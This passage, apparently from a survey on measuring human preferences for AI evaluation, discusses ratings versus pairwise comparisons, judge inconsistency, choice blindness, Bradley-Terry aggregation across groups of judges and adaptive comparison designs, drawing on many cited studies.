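Choices and ratings can put the same options in systematically different orders, which wouldn't happen if both reflected one underlying quality plus noise. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of gambles. In a typical pair, one gamble offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the other offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the first but put a higher price on the second. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so random error can't explain the pattern.

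The usual explanation is that the answer format changes how people weigh the attributes. Someone who has to name a price focuses more on the prizes. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic found a related effect in 1988, using two road-safety programmes. One would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, and the other would leave 570 and cost $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% picked the one with fewer casualties. When others filled in a missing cost to make the two equally attractive, only 4% gave a figure that implied they preferred that programme at the original costs. People seem to give extra weight to the attribute they consider most important when they choose. For AI responses, this suggests that accuracy would count for more in choices than in ratings.

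Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared the two formats on responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model of that year. Thirteen crowd workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared pairs and could answer "equal". Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into preferences and found that the two formats disagreed in about 58% of 500 pairs. (Their table for people gives 59.4%, and their table for GPT-3.5-Turbo gives 58%. The text has the two figures the other way round.)

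Most of this disagreement involves ties. The comparisons produced "equal" for 30.9% of pairs and the converted ratings for 40.8%, but often not for the same pairs.

| Result for a pair | Share of 500 human cases |
|---|---|
| Both formats give the same answer | 40.6% |
| One format gives "equal", the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats give opposite winners | 14.2% |

When both formats gave a winner, they picked the same one about two thirds of the time. This is still poor, but people who used the same format didn't agree much better. Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, counting half a point if only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. The same rule gives 63.1% between ratings and comparisons, but that figure combines three workers on each side, which should raise agreement. Format may therefore still have some effect,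 but much of the 58% is ordinary disagreement between people judging responses of similar quality.

There is little evidence of a systematic reversal like the one with the gambles. Bansal and colleagues report that people gave dense responses higher ratings but favoured accuracy when comparing responses, which would fit the road-safety result. In one of their examples, however, the workers who compared the two responses preferred the denser one, while those who rated them penalised it.

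The answer format also affected an evaluation of AI systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses directly, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the ratings-trained model's picks won 39.2%. When people rated the responses instead, the two models' picks did almost equally well. A six-point difference on 553 prompts is only modest evidence.

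Later human data are more reassuring, though nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with separate groups and current AI models. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, the same workers scored and compared the responses, and the two formats produced similar numbers of ties. The scores were equal in about 27% of tasks, and the combined preference was neutral in 22%. In *Contrastive ESA*, the professional translators' scores depended very little on which other translations they could see.

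A direct test would pair accurate but clumsy responses with well-written ones that contain a small error. One group would choose between the two responses in each pair, and another would rate them. If accuracy influences choices more than ratings, the accurate response should win more often in the first group. Random error in people's judgments would only push both groups' results towards 50%.

### Irrelevant features

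Tripathi and colleagues found that comparisons were easier to manipulate than ratings, but they tested only LLM judges. They had four open-weight models judge pairs of responses, then rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its content. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the pair and in about 9% when they scored each response separately.

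One reason is that responses scored separately often get the same score. In the test on formatting instructions, the judges gave equally good responses identical scores 85–93% of the time, but when comparing them directly, they called a tie only 2–7% of the time, even though a tie was the right answer. However, a coarse scale could also hide real differences, and it would then resist manipulation only because it is insensitive to changes of any kind.

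Another experiment partly answers this objection. Tripathi and colleagues tested pairs in which one response followed all its instructions and the other broke some of them. Comparisons and separate scores both usually identified the better response. When the worse response was made more assertive, accuracy fell sharply for comparisons but hardly changed for separate scores. Separate scoring therefore had a real advantage in this task, where each instruction was either followed or not.

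People may behave differently on less clear-cut tasks. In 1996 Christopher Hsee had people price two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries in perfect condition and the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the smaller one ($24 against $20), while those who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 against $19). Without a comparison, 10,000 entries means little to most buyers, but a torn cover is obviously bad. In this case, people gave too much weight to a superficial feature when they judged the dictionaries separately, not when they compared them.

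The same could happen with AI responses. A reader may not notice that an explanation omits an important exception until another response mentions it. No one seems to have repeated Tripathi and colleagues' rewriting experiment with people, so we don't know which format makes them less susceptible to an assertive tone.

### Combining ratings and comparisons

Ratings and comparisons can share a scale if the analyst treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary response of borderline quality. For a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, this gives

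P(thumbs up) = 1/(1 + e^−(s − t))

where s is the response's scale value and t is the borderline. The ratings add what comparisons can't supply, the position of t, so a score above t means that people are more likely than not to approve.

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, generalised this model and tested it on simulated judgments of 100 items. When ratings and comparisons cost the same and the program chose items at random, mixing the two gave no advantage. Mixing helped when the ranking of the best items mattered most, comparisons cost more than ratings, and the first ratings determined which items to compare. In the most favourable case, a correlation weighted towards the top items rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. It stayed near 0.9 as long as each format received at least 10% of the budget. But that budget would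 have paid for 100,000 ratings, or 1,000 per item, and the simulated raters all used the same borderline.

In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) consider smaller budgets, again in simulation. Their program decides after each answer whether to ask for another thumbs-up rating or another comparison. Ratings are useful early on, since most randomly chosen pairs would include at least one item with no chance of being selected. Comparisons become more useful once the program has found the contenders. Goldberger and Rudi warn that a program that simply minimises uncertainty will ask for too many ratings. Ratings reveal the average quality of all the items, which makes every estimate more precise but doesn't help to choose between the items.

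### Choosing a format

Comparisons usually work better than ratings for ordering responses of similar quality, because a judge's generous mood cancels out in a comparison but not between ratings given on different days. In Thurstone's model, if the dispersions are equal and the responses are close, a single forced choice carries more information about the gap than two separate ratings once the correlation r between the judge's impressions of the two responses exceeds about 0.36. This is true even if the ratings are perfectly fine-grained and all judges use the scale the same way.

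A tie option does not harm the ranking if the analyst models ties instead of discarding them. The tie option should distinguish "both good" from "both bad", because otherwise two useless answers and two excellent ones would produce the same data. Forced choice is simpler when judges might use ties to avoid reading carefully.

To measure how far apart responses are, evaluators should ask for graded preferences and estimate the thresholds between grades, ideally letting them vary somewhat between judges. Forced choices can also measure these gaps, but only until nearly everyone agrees. Larger gaps must be measured through a chain of comparisons with intermediate responses. Differences between category ratings are less suitable because the steps between categories may be unequal. Magnitude estimates are the hardest to justify because researchers still dispute what the numbers mean.

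Comparisons alone can't show whether a response is good enough, because the better of two responses may still be dangerous or wrong. Evaluators should ask this directly and define the standard concretely, for example whether a pharmacist could send the answer to a patient without correcting it. The share of judges who say yes is then meaningful on its own and comparable across prompts, as long as the judges apply the same standard. Evaluators who also need a ranking can ask this question first, then use the remaining judgments to compare the responses that pass.

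## Variation within a judge and disagreement between judges

Every percentage in the previous sections could come from one person asked many times or from many people asked once. Thurstone's law for a single judge (Case I) also applies to a group (Case II) only if the group's impressions of each item form a bell curve. Thurstone considered this assumption safe for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting and English compositions. He added that it holds only if the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of a specimen.

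AI responses contain many such elements, including jokes, bullet points and apologies. Suppose half of the judges place a response that opens with a joke at 2 on the scale and the other half place it at −2, so its average is 0. For any one judge, the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions is 1. The table shows how often judges prefer this response to plain responses whose positions they all agree on.

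| Plain opponent's scale value | Wins among judges who like the joke | Wins among judges who dislike it | Wins overall | Wins if opinions formed a bell curve with the same average and variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 99.9% | 16% | 58% | 67% |
| −2 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 81% |
| −3 | 100% | 84% | 92% | 91% |

No single bell curve fits the overall column. The difference would need a standard deviation of 5.0 to match the result against the opponent at −1, but 2.1 to match the result against the opponent at −3. Giving the response its own dispersion (see "Items that are judged less consistently than others") therefore doesn't fix the model when the group is split.

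### Asking the same judge twice

The win percentage for a single pair can't show whether judges disagree with each other or are all guessing. A wins 50% of the time if half of the judges always pick A and half always pick B, but also if every judge guesses. Asking all the judges again separates the two cases, because judges with fixed preferences repeat their answers, while guessers do so only about half the time.

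For cases in between, let p be the chance that a particular judge picks A. If the judge has forgotten the first answer, the second matches it with probability p² + (1 − p)². Each of the three groups below picks A 70% of the time overall.

| Group | Same judge gives the same answer twice | Two different judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 58% | 58% |
| Half pick A 90% of the time, half 50% | 66% | 58% |
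| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 100% | 58% |

The difference between the two columns is twice the variance of p across judges, so it measures how divided the group is. In the first group, A is slightly better for everyone. In the last group, a system that always produces A gives 30% of people a response they firmly consider worse.

### How often people repeat their choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured how often people repeat their own preferences. Participants compared two AI responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier ratings. They preferred the same response in 51 of the pairs (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when the first rating had been "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it had been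 "slightly better".

The sample has only 75 repeats. Even if they were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and repeats by the same person are not fully independent. The 15-point difference between strong and weak preferences is in the expected direction but is only 1.4 standard errors. The study nevertheless relied on this difference when it trained and tested its reward model only on the 291 pairs with a "much better" answer.

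Judges could answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a change, which lowers the overall rate. But a language model had selected the pairs for large differences between the responses, which probably raises it.

We would expect someone who picks one response in a pair 80% of the time to agree with their own earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A reward model can predict that person's choices more accurately than their earlier choice does, because always predicting the preferred response would be right 80% of the time.

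A much larger study, of kidney allocation rather than AI responses, found similar rates. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts reshuffled each time.

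On average, 6–20% of a person's answers to a repeated pair differed from that person's usual answer. Comparing two answers with each other gives a higher rate of disagreement. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time has a self-agreement of 68%, as in the study of AI responses, and someone who does so 6% of the time has a self-agreement of 89%. People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. These 404 people had passed attention checks and kept coming back, so they were probably more careful than most crowd workers.

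Keswani and colleagues also concluded that some people had changed how they weighed the facts. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and found that agreement between the models fell slightly as more time passed. But 60 answers are few for estimating eight weights, so a person who merely wavers will also produce different models from one session to the next. One of their measures of change adds up squared differences between sessions, so it can't go down. A cleaner test would compare repeats within a session with repeats in different sessions. Wavering lowers both kinds of agreement equally, so lower agreement between sessions than within them would indicate a lasting change of mind.

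People may also judge an output differently because they imagine a different use for it. In *DRACULA* (2026), 18 people chose which actions an AI research assistant should take, then chose again for four of their queries five months later. Their consistency was 0.67 overall and ranged from 0.43 to 0.95 between individuals, on a measure where 1 means identical selections. One person first wanted a report to begin by defining fall detection because the definition suited the intended audience. Later, they rejected the definition because they already knew what a fall was. Stating in the task who would read the report might have prevented this change.

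General preferences seem steadier than individual choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people who had described two years earlier how they wanted AI to behave. When shown their old descriptions, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although nearly half made some edits, and people may be inclined to endorse something they wrote themselves. But when the same people rated and ranked four AI models after talking to them, their highest-rated model was also their first-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. This compares two answer formats within one sitting, so it isn't a retest, but it suggests that a single answer is an imprecise measure even before people have had time to change their minds.

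### Choice blindness

Repeating a question shows whether people make the same choice again. Experiments on choice blindness instead test whether people notice when someone changes the record of their earlier choice.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran such an experiment with 50 crowd workers. They saw two AI responses side by side, picked the better one and explained their choice on the next page. On four trials per person, that page showed only the response they had rejected and presented it as their choice. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

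Some explanations applied only to the answer that had been swapped in. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer for its accuracy, although it described Lucifer itself as a planet.

The experiment shows that people are poor at noticing when their choices have been recorded wrongly, so evaluators can't count on judges to catch these errors. A plausible written explanation doesn't prove that the choice was recorded correctly or that the judge made it for the stated reason.

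But the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants made them with both responses in view, before any swap, and a person can compare two unfamiliar texts carefully but soon forget which one they picked. Some explanations described the original response instead of the one on the page, so those participants still remembered something about it. Nine participants described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards but never objected during the task, perhaps because crowd workers are reluctant to contradict the people who pay them. Many of the pairs were probably close in quality, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and swaps are easier to miss in close pairs.

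Wu argues more broadly that the way people are asked shapes the preferences used to train AI models. Wu may be right, but an annotation platform normally stores a choice before anyone explains it, so failing to notice a later swap doesn't corrupt the stored data. Showing participants the same pairs again a few days later would better test whether the swaps changed their preferences. If they returned to their original choices, their failure to notice the swaps would reflect only poor memory. They might not, since Wu cites earlier experiments in which false feedback about faces and political attitudes influenced later choices.

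Wu also falsely told 15 LLM judges that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine accepted the claim in at most 1.5% of cases, but all of them could reread their earlier answers. When the earlier answer contained the choice without any reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. The test measures how well a model uses the text in its context, so it isn't evidence about human memory.

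### Answers that may express no preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a more basic objection, that some answers may not express a preference at all. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. They sort answers into four categories:

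- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change on another occasion.
- A measurement artefact results from a problem with the task, such as careless reading or confusing instructions.
- A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and when the wording changes.

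Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset, in which people rated AI responses on a scale from 1 to 100 without seeing the numbers. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person, 136 pairs (20%) had ratings at least 15 points apart. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, response and AI model were exactly the same. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

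The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases, but this doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all annotations, because the 44 include only inconsistent cases. Inconsistent ratings of a greeting count as non-attitudes because a greeting seems to offer no basis for a preference, so the finding that inconsistency on such content reflects non-attitudes is partly built into the definition. The inconsistency could also come from the responses shown alongside the greeting. PRISM participants rated up to four opening responses together, and the same greeting may look poor beside a friendlier one and good beside an irrelevant one.

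The second test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered to mean the same thing. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where one person rated both prompts in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdowns.

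The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could produce the same pattern. If so, removing inconsistent annotators would favour people who use the top of the scale, whether or not their views are more genuine.

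Both tests rely on ratings, which can also vary because people forget how they used the scale earlier. The tests can't show how often people choose between two responses without having a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

Variable choices can still carry a weak signal. Someone who picks A over B on 75% of occasions has a weak preference for A, and Thurstone used this kind of variation to measure the distance between items. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such choices can be defensible, but they are concerned that the usual models don't distinguish these choices from pure guessing, or from choices that change with irrelevant features such as wording and order.

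Pure guessing does limited damage. If 40% of judges guess and the rest pick A 80% of the time, A still wins 68% overall, so the order is right, but the gap shrinks from 0.84 to 0.47 standard deviations of the difference. Guessing distorts comparisons between gaps if judges guess more often on some pairs than on others, for example because they know less about the subject.

In Wu's experiments, reversing 10% of the training labels at random, which is equivalent to having 20% of judges guess, lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average difference between its scores for chosen and rejected responses had halved by the time 16% of the labels were reversed (33% for a larger model). The model also got worse at picking among many candidate responses as more labels were reversed. With half of the labels reversed, the training data contained no information about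 preferences, and the scores correlated more strongly with response length than before.

Choices that follow an irrelevant feature are a more serious problem than guesses. Collecting more judgments makes the percentage more precise but doesn't reduce the error these choices cause.

### How a reward model combines different groups

Even when each judge's preferences are firm, a single score per response has to combine them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judge's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the judge is or what instructions the judge received. They proved that a standard reward model, fitted with Bradley-Terry, ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule's score, which here is the average share of choices that a response wins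 against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

Suppose judges compare a short, a medium and a long answer to the same question, and their preferences are as follows.

| Judges | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Short | Medium | Long |
| 40% | Medium | Long | Short |

The short answer wins 60% of the time against each of the others. The medium answer wins 40% of the time against the short one and always beats the long one, for an average of 70%. The long answer averages 20%. Bradley-Terry therefore gives the medium answer the highest score, even though a majority prefers the short answer to each of the others. (This can happen without the majority cycles discussed in "Cyclic preferences".) If the long answer were removed from the data, the short one would come first.

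The medium answer may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody likes it least. But developers didn't choose this compromise, and it depends on which other responses they included. Judges can also manipulate the result. If the 60% pretended to like the medium answer least, its average would fall to 40%, and the short answer would win with 60%.

The Borda count also does not reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an invented college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, while a minority of users badly need that information. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the other 20%. The average value is +1.2, but only 20% of users prefer the answer that mentions the grant, so the reward model scores it lower.

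No method can always recover the average value of each response from pairwise choices, however many judgments it has. The estimated order of the responses is still correct if hidden context adds noise that is independent between responses and has the same well-behaved distribution for all of them. These are essentially the assumptions of Case V, applied to a group instead of a single judge.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. They used a dataset from Anthropic in which some judges had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an AI model into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the low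 end of its predicted distribution reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

In this case, the developers knew which instructions each judge had followed, so they could have trained two separate reward models. When developers don't know this, they can't tell from a wide predicted distribution whether judges disagree with each other or each judge is inconsistent.

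Later work has tried to give the model the missing context. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a small Llama model on PRISM. The pooled version learned from everyone's preferences together, and the personalised version also learned a separate set of numbers for each person. When people later saw one response from each of four models, they picked the personalised version 31.8% of the time and the pooled version 28.5%. After longer conversations, they rated the personalised version 1.5 points higher out of 100. Pooling therefore made the model only slightly worse for these people on average, although the difference could be larger for people with unusual preferences. PRISM contains only about 46 ratings per person, which may be too few to learn what makes someone's preferences different.

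### Hidden repeats and multiple judges

Hidden repeats are the most direct way to measure how consistent each judge is. The evaluator shows a judge some of the same pairs again, preferably days later and with the two responses in the opposite order. If the order stayed the same, a judge who always picked the first response would appear perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this design when asking people how similar two AI responses were. In 24 repeats with the order reversed, people gave exactly the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning.

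Another common check compares a judge's answers with an expert's. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) used a statistical model to compare this check with repeated questions, and found that repeats were more informative over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when preferences were close to evenly split. A careful judge can disagree with an expert about a close pair but should usually agree with their own earlier answer. Consistency doesn't guarantee good judgment, though, because someone who always picks the longer response will give the same answer each time.

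Repeats are also better for measuring a whole group than for rating individuals. With 20 repeats from one judge, a self-agreement of 68% has a standard error of 10 points. With 500 repeats spread across many judges, the standard error is about 2 points.

An evaluator needs several judges per pair to see how much they disagree, and the amount depends on how the evaluator counts ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing AI-generated research ideas gave the same answer in 44% of comparisons and picked opposite winners in 10%. In the other 46%, only one of them called a tie. Two LLM judges gave the same answer in 82% of comparisons, so agreement between LLM judges is a poor guide to how much people would agree.

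Evaluators should keep the individual votes, not just the majority's choice. If each judge picks A 60% of the time, a majority vote removes noise. But if 60% of judges firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, a vote among three random judges favours A 65% of the time and a vote among hundreds almost always does, so larger panels hide the minority more completely. Evaluators should also store an anonymous identifier for each judge, which takes almost no effort. Without it, nobody can match a judge's repeated answers or fit any of the models below.

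### Models of different judges

One such model gives each judge a consistency parameter. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, use a version of Thurstone's model in which the difference between two scale values is multiplied by c, which is larger for more consistent judges. With the logistic curve, this gives

P(i chosen) = 1/(1 + e^−c(si − sj))

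If one response is better by 1 unit, a judge with c = 2 picks it 88% of the time and a judge with c = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. When responses are closely matched, one choice by the first judge gives as much information as 16 by the second. Xie and colleagues proved that if judges differ in this way, estimating each judge's c gives more precise scores in large samples than assuming the same c for all of them.

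The model assumes that all judges share an underlying order. Xie and colleagues intend it for tasks such as estimating how hard a delivery route is, where disagreement mostly reflects differences in expertise. It is risky when people want different things. If 70% of judges rank a set of responses in one order and the other 30% consistently rank them in reverse, the best fit gives the minority a c close to zero and treats their preferences as noise. Hidden repeats would expose the error, because the minority would contradict themselves less often than judges who were guessing.

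If the minority is consistent, the evaluator can estimate a separate scale for each group. This is easiest when the groups, such as doctors and patients, are known in advance. Finding unknown groups requires many judgments from each person, and choices between two responses are generally not enough (see "Pairs that resemble each other"). The evaluator still has to decide how to combine the scales or whether to serve the groups differently, but the decision is now explicit.

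### Clearer criteria

Some disagreement between judges comes from ambiguous wording in the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one judge may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each judge can still answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem, but defining the criterion or asking about each quality separately would.

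*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how experts compared long AI-written reports. At least three experts judged each pair on whether the reports answered the question, and on their usefulness, completeness and coherence, using that order of priority when the criteria conflicted. Before starting, each expert had to match at least 80% of the researchers' labels on 20 practice pairs, and similar pairs reappeared throughout the work as a check. Experts normally spent 10–15 minutes on a pair, and judgments made in under three minutes triggered a review.

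These steps seem sensible, but Lv and colleagues didn't compare the results with judgments collected without them. They also checked each judge's answers against those of other judges and the authors, but not against the judge's own earlier answers. Higher agreement could mean that the experts understood the task better, or that the screening removed people whose preferences differed from the authors'. Evaluators can make the second less likely by screening judges only with pairs in which one response is plainly wrong, for example because it contradicts itself or answers a different question.

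## Which pairs to show and how often

With a budget of 1,000 judgments, an evaluator can have people judge ten pairs 100 times each or 1,000 pairs once each. The choice of pairs also matters, because some provide far more information than others. Thurstone pointed out in 1927 that shares of 55% and 99% aren't equally reliable, even when they come from the same number of judgments. If N judgments give one item a share p, the standard error of the distance between the two items is

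√(p(1 − p)/N) / Z

measured in standard deviations of the difference between the two impressions. Z is the height of the bell curve at the normal deviate for p.

| Share for the better item | Standard error of the distance after 100 judgments | Judgments needed to match 100 judgments of an even pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | 100 |
| 55% | 0.13 | 101 |
| 70% | 0.13 | 111 |
| 80% | 0.14 | 130 |
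| 90% | 0.17 | 186 |
| 99% | 0.37 | 887 |

A share near 99% varies little from sample to sample, but small changes in it correspond to large changes in distance. Going from 98% to 99% adds about as much distance as going from 50% to 60%. The difference between extreme and even pairs is larger under Bradley-Terry, where the information from each judgment is proportional to p(1 − p), so a 99% pair needs about 25 times as many judgments as an even one to estimate its distance as precisely.

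Lopsided pairs are also sensitive to mistakes. If judges click the wrong response 2% of the time, a true share of 99% becomes 97% and the estimated distance shrinks from 2.33 to 1.89. A true share of 55% would barely change.

These are reasons to show close pairs, but judges are least stable on them. Someone who picks a response 90% of the time will give the same answer twice 82% of the time, whereas someone who picks it 55% of the time will repeat their answer only 50.5% of the time. Small biases can also reverse the result on close pairs. If a response that people prefer 48% of the time always comes first, an order effect of γ = 0.3 makes it win 55% of the time. Counterbalancing the order is therefore especially important for close pairs.

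### Complete and incomplete designs

In a complete design, people judge every pair. Ten items make 45 pairs and 100 items make 4,950. An incomplete design uses only some of the pairs, and its precision depends on which ones. The table shows three ways of dividing 900 judgments among pairs of ten closely matched items.

| Design | Judgments | Smallest standard error between two items | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
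| Complete | 45 pairs, 20 each | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Every item against one baseline | 9 pairs, 100 each | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Chain (A–B, B–C and so on) | 9 pairs, 100 each | 0.13 | 0.38 |

In the complete design, 20 direct judgments of A and B are as informative as 100, because people also compare both items with each of the other eight, and each of these indirect comparisons is worth another ten direct judgments. In the chain, errors add up from link to link. The baseline design can put items in the wrong order when their dispersions are unequal; it looks adequate here only because the table assumes equal dispersions.

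Evaluators can estimate such errors before collecting any data. *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo* simulated experiments under Case V and found that how much the results varied could be predicted from the number of items and observations.

An incomplete design also has to be connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. If the items form two groups with no comparisons between them, the judgments contain no information about which group is better. Even a connected design can fail if one item wins all its comparisons, because that item's best-fitting scale value is then infinite. Analysts usually avoid this with a penalty that pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

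For large sets, researchers usually compare each item with a few randomly chosen others. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, cite a guideline of about ten comparisons per item. The guideline comes from *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, a meta-analysis of 101 datasets by Kinnear, Jones and Davies.

That guideline comes mostly from assessing students' work, which varies widely in quality. If the items' scale values have a standard deviation of 1, in the table's units, ten comparisons per item give a reliability of roughly 0.8. If the standard deviation is 0.4, as it might be for several good answers from one AI model, the reliability falls below 0.5, so closely matched responses need many more comparisons each.

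### How an adaptive method picks the next pair

An adaptive design uses the results so far to choose the next pair. The simplest version is the Swiss tournament used in chess. The first round pairs items at random, and each later round pairs items with the same number of wins.

The first widely used system for school assessment began with four Swiss rounds. Kimbell (2021) describes in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* how it then re-estimated all the scale values after every round and looked for pairs 0.67 apart in log-odds, where the better item has two-to-one odds of winning. Such a pair provides about 90% as much information as an evenly matched pair and is easier to judge.

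Bayesian methods also take into account the uncertainty of each estimate. Suppose items A and B have estimated values of 1.0 and 1.1, each with a standard error of 0.5, while C and D have values of 0.2 and 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.1. Both pairs are close, but another judgment of C and D would change little because those estimates are already precise. For each possible pair, the program calculates how much each outcome would change the estimates and averages the two changes, weighted by their probabilities. It then picks the pair with the largest expected change.

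Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, compared six procedures on simulated sets of 8, 16 and 32 sounds. Their own method, which pairs items with similar scores while keeping the whole set connected, recovered the ranking best. A Bayesian method generally gave the most accurate scores. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairs and sometimes did worse. When the sounds were harder to tell apart and 30% of the outcomes were reversed, the Swiss tournament and their own method could outperform the Bayesian method, probably because the Bayesian method had relied on misleading early estimates.

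Jayasinghe and colleagues also found that the best selection rule depends on the amount of noise. At a moderate noise level, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices had little effect on the ranking. This is a milder test than Webb and Picinali's, since half of the random choices are still right.

These simulations spread the errors evenly over the pairs, but real judges can be worse. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026) collected human judgments of images from 28 AI compression models. When they repeatedly resampled the judges, a Bayesian Bradley-Terry analysis identified the top model on an official leaderboard 99% of the time with judges who had passed checks of their eyesight and screens, but only 24% with judges who had not been checked.

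Adding a parameter for how often each judge guesses raised the second figure to 61%. The agreement between the complete ranking and the leaderboard hardly changed, so the parameter mattered mainly for finding the winner. It also requires enough comparisons from each judge to distinguish careful judges from careless ones. (Two of the three authors worked for a company that sells such analyses and paid for the study.)

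A simpler way to adapt is to narrow the field in stages. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between AI systems that make teaching videos. An LLM judge reduced the field to ten systems, 59 people made 246 comparisons of those ten, and experts then ranked the top three.

With 246 comparisons spread evenly over the ten systems, the standard error of the difference between any two would be about 0.24. Two systems would be hard to separate unless people preferred one at least 68% of the time. This precision is enough to remove the weakest systems but not to pick a winner from a close group. The finalists made new videos for new tasks, so lucky votes in the earlier stage didn't count towards the final result. The LLM judge identified the weak systems but gave the strongest ones nearly identical scores, and its ranking of them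 didn't match people's preferences.

### How adaptive selection inflates reliability

Studies of comparative judgment usually report a statistic called scale separation reliability, the share of the variance in the estimated scale values that isn't due to estimation error:

reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error)/(variance of the estimated scale values)

Anything that artificially stretches a scale makes it look more reliable. In the school trial that Kimbell describes, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of about 350 design portfolios. The scale values had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, which gives a reliability of 0.95. With the same standard error but a standard deviation of 1.5, the reliability would have been only 0.80.

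Adaptive selection can inflate reliability estimates. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015), Bramley and Wheadon simulated adaptive assessments and obtained reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data.

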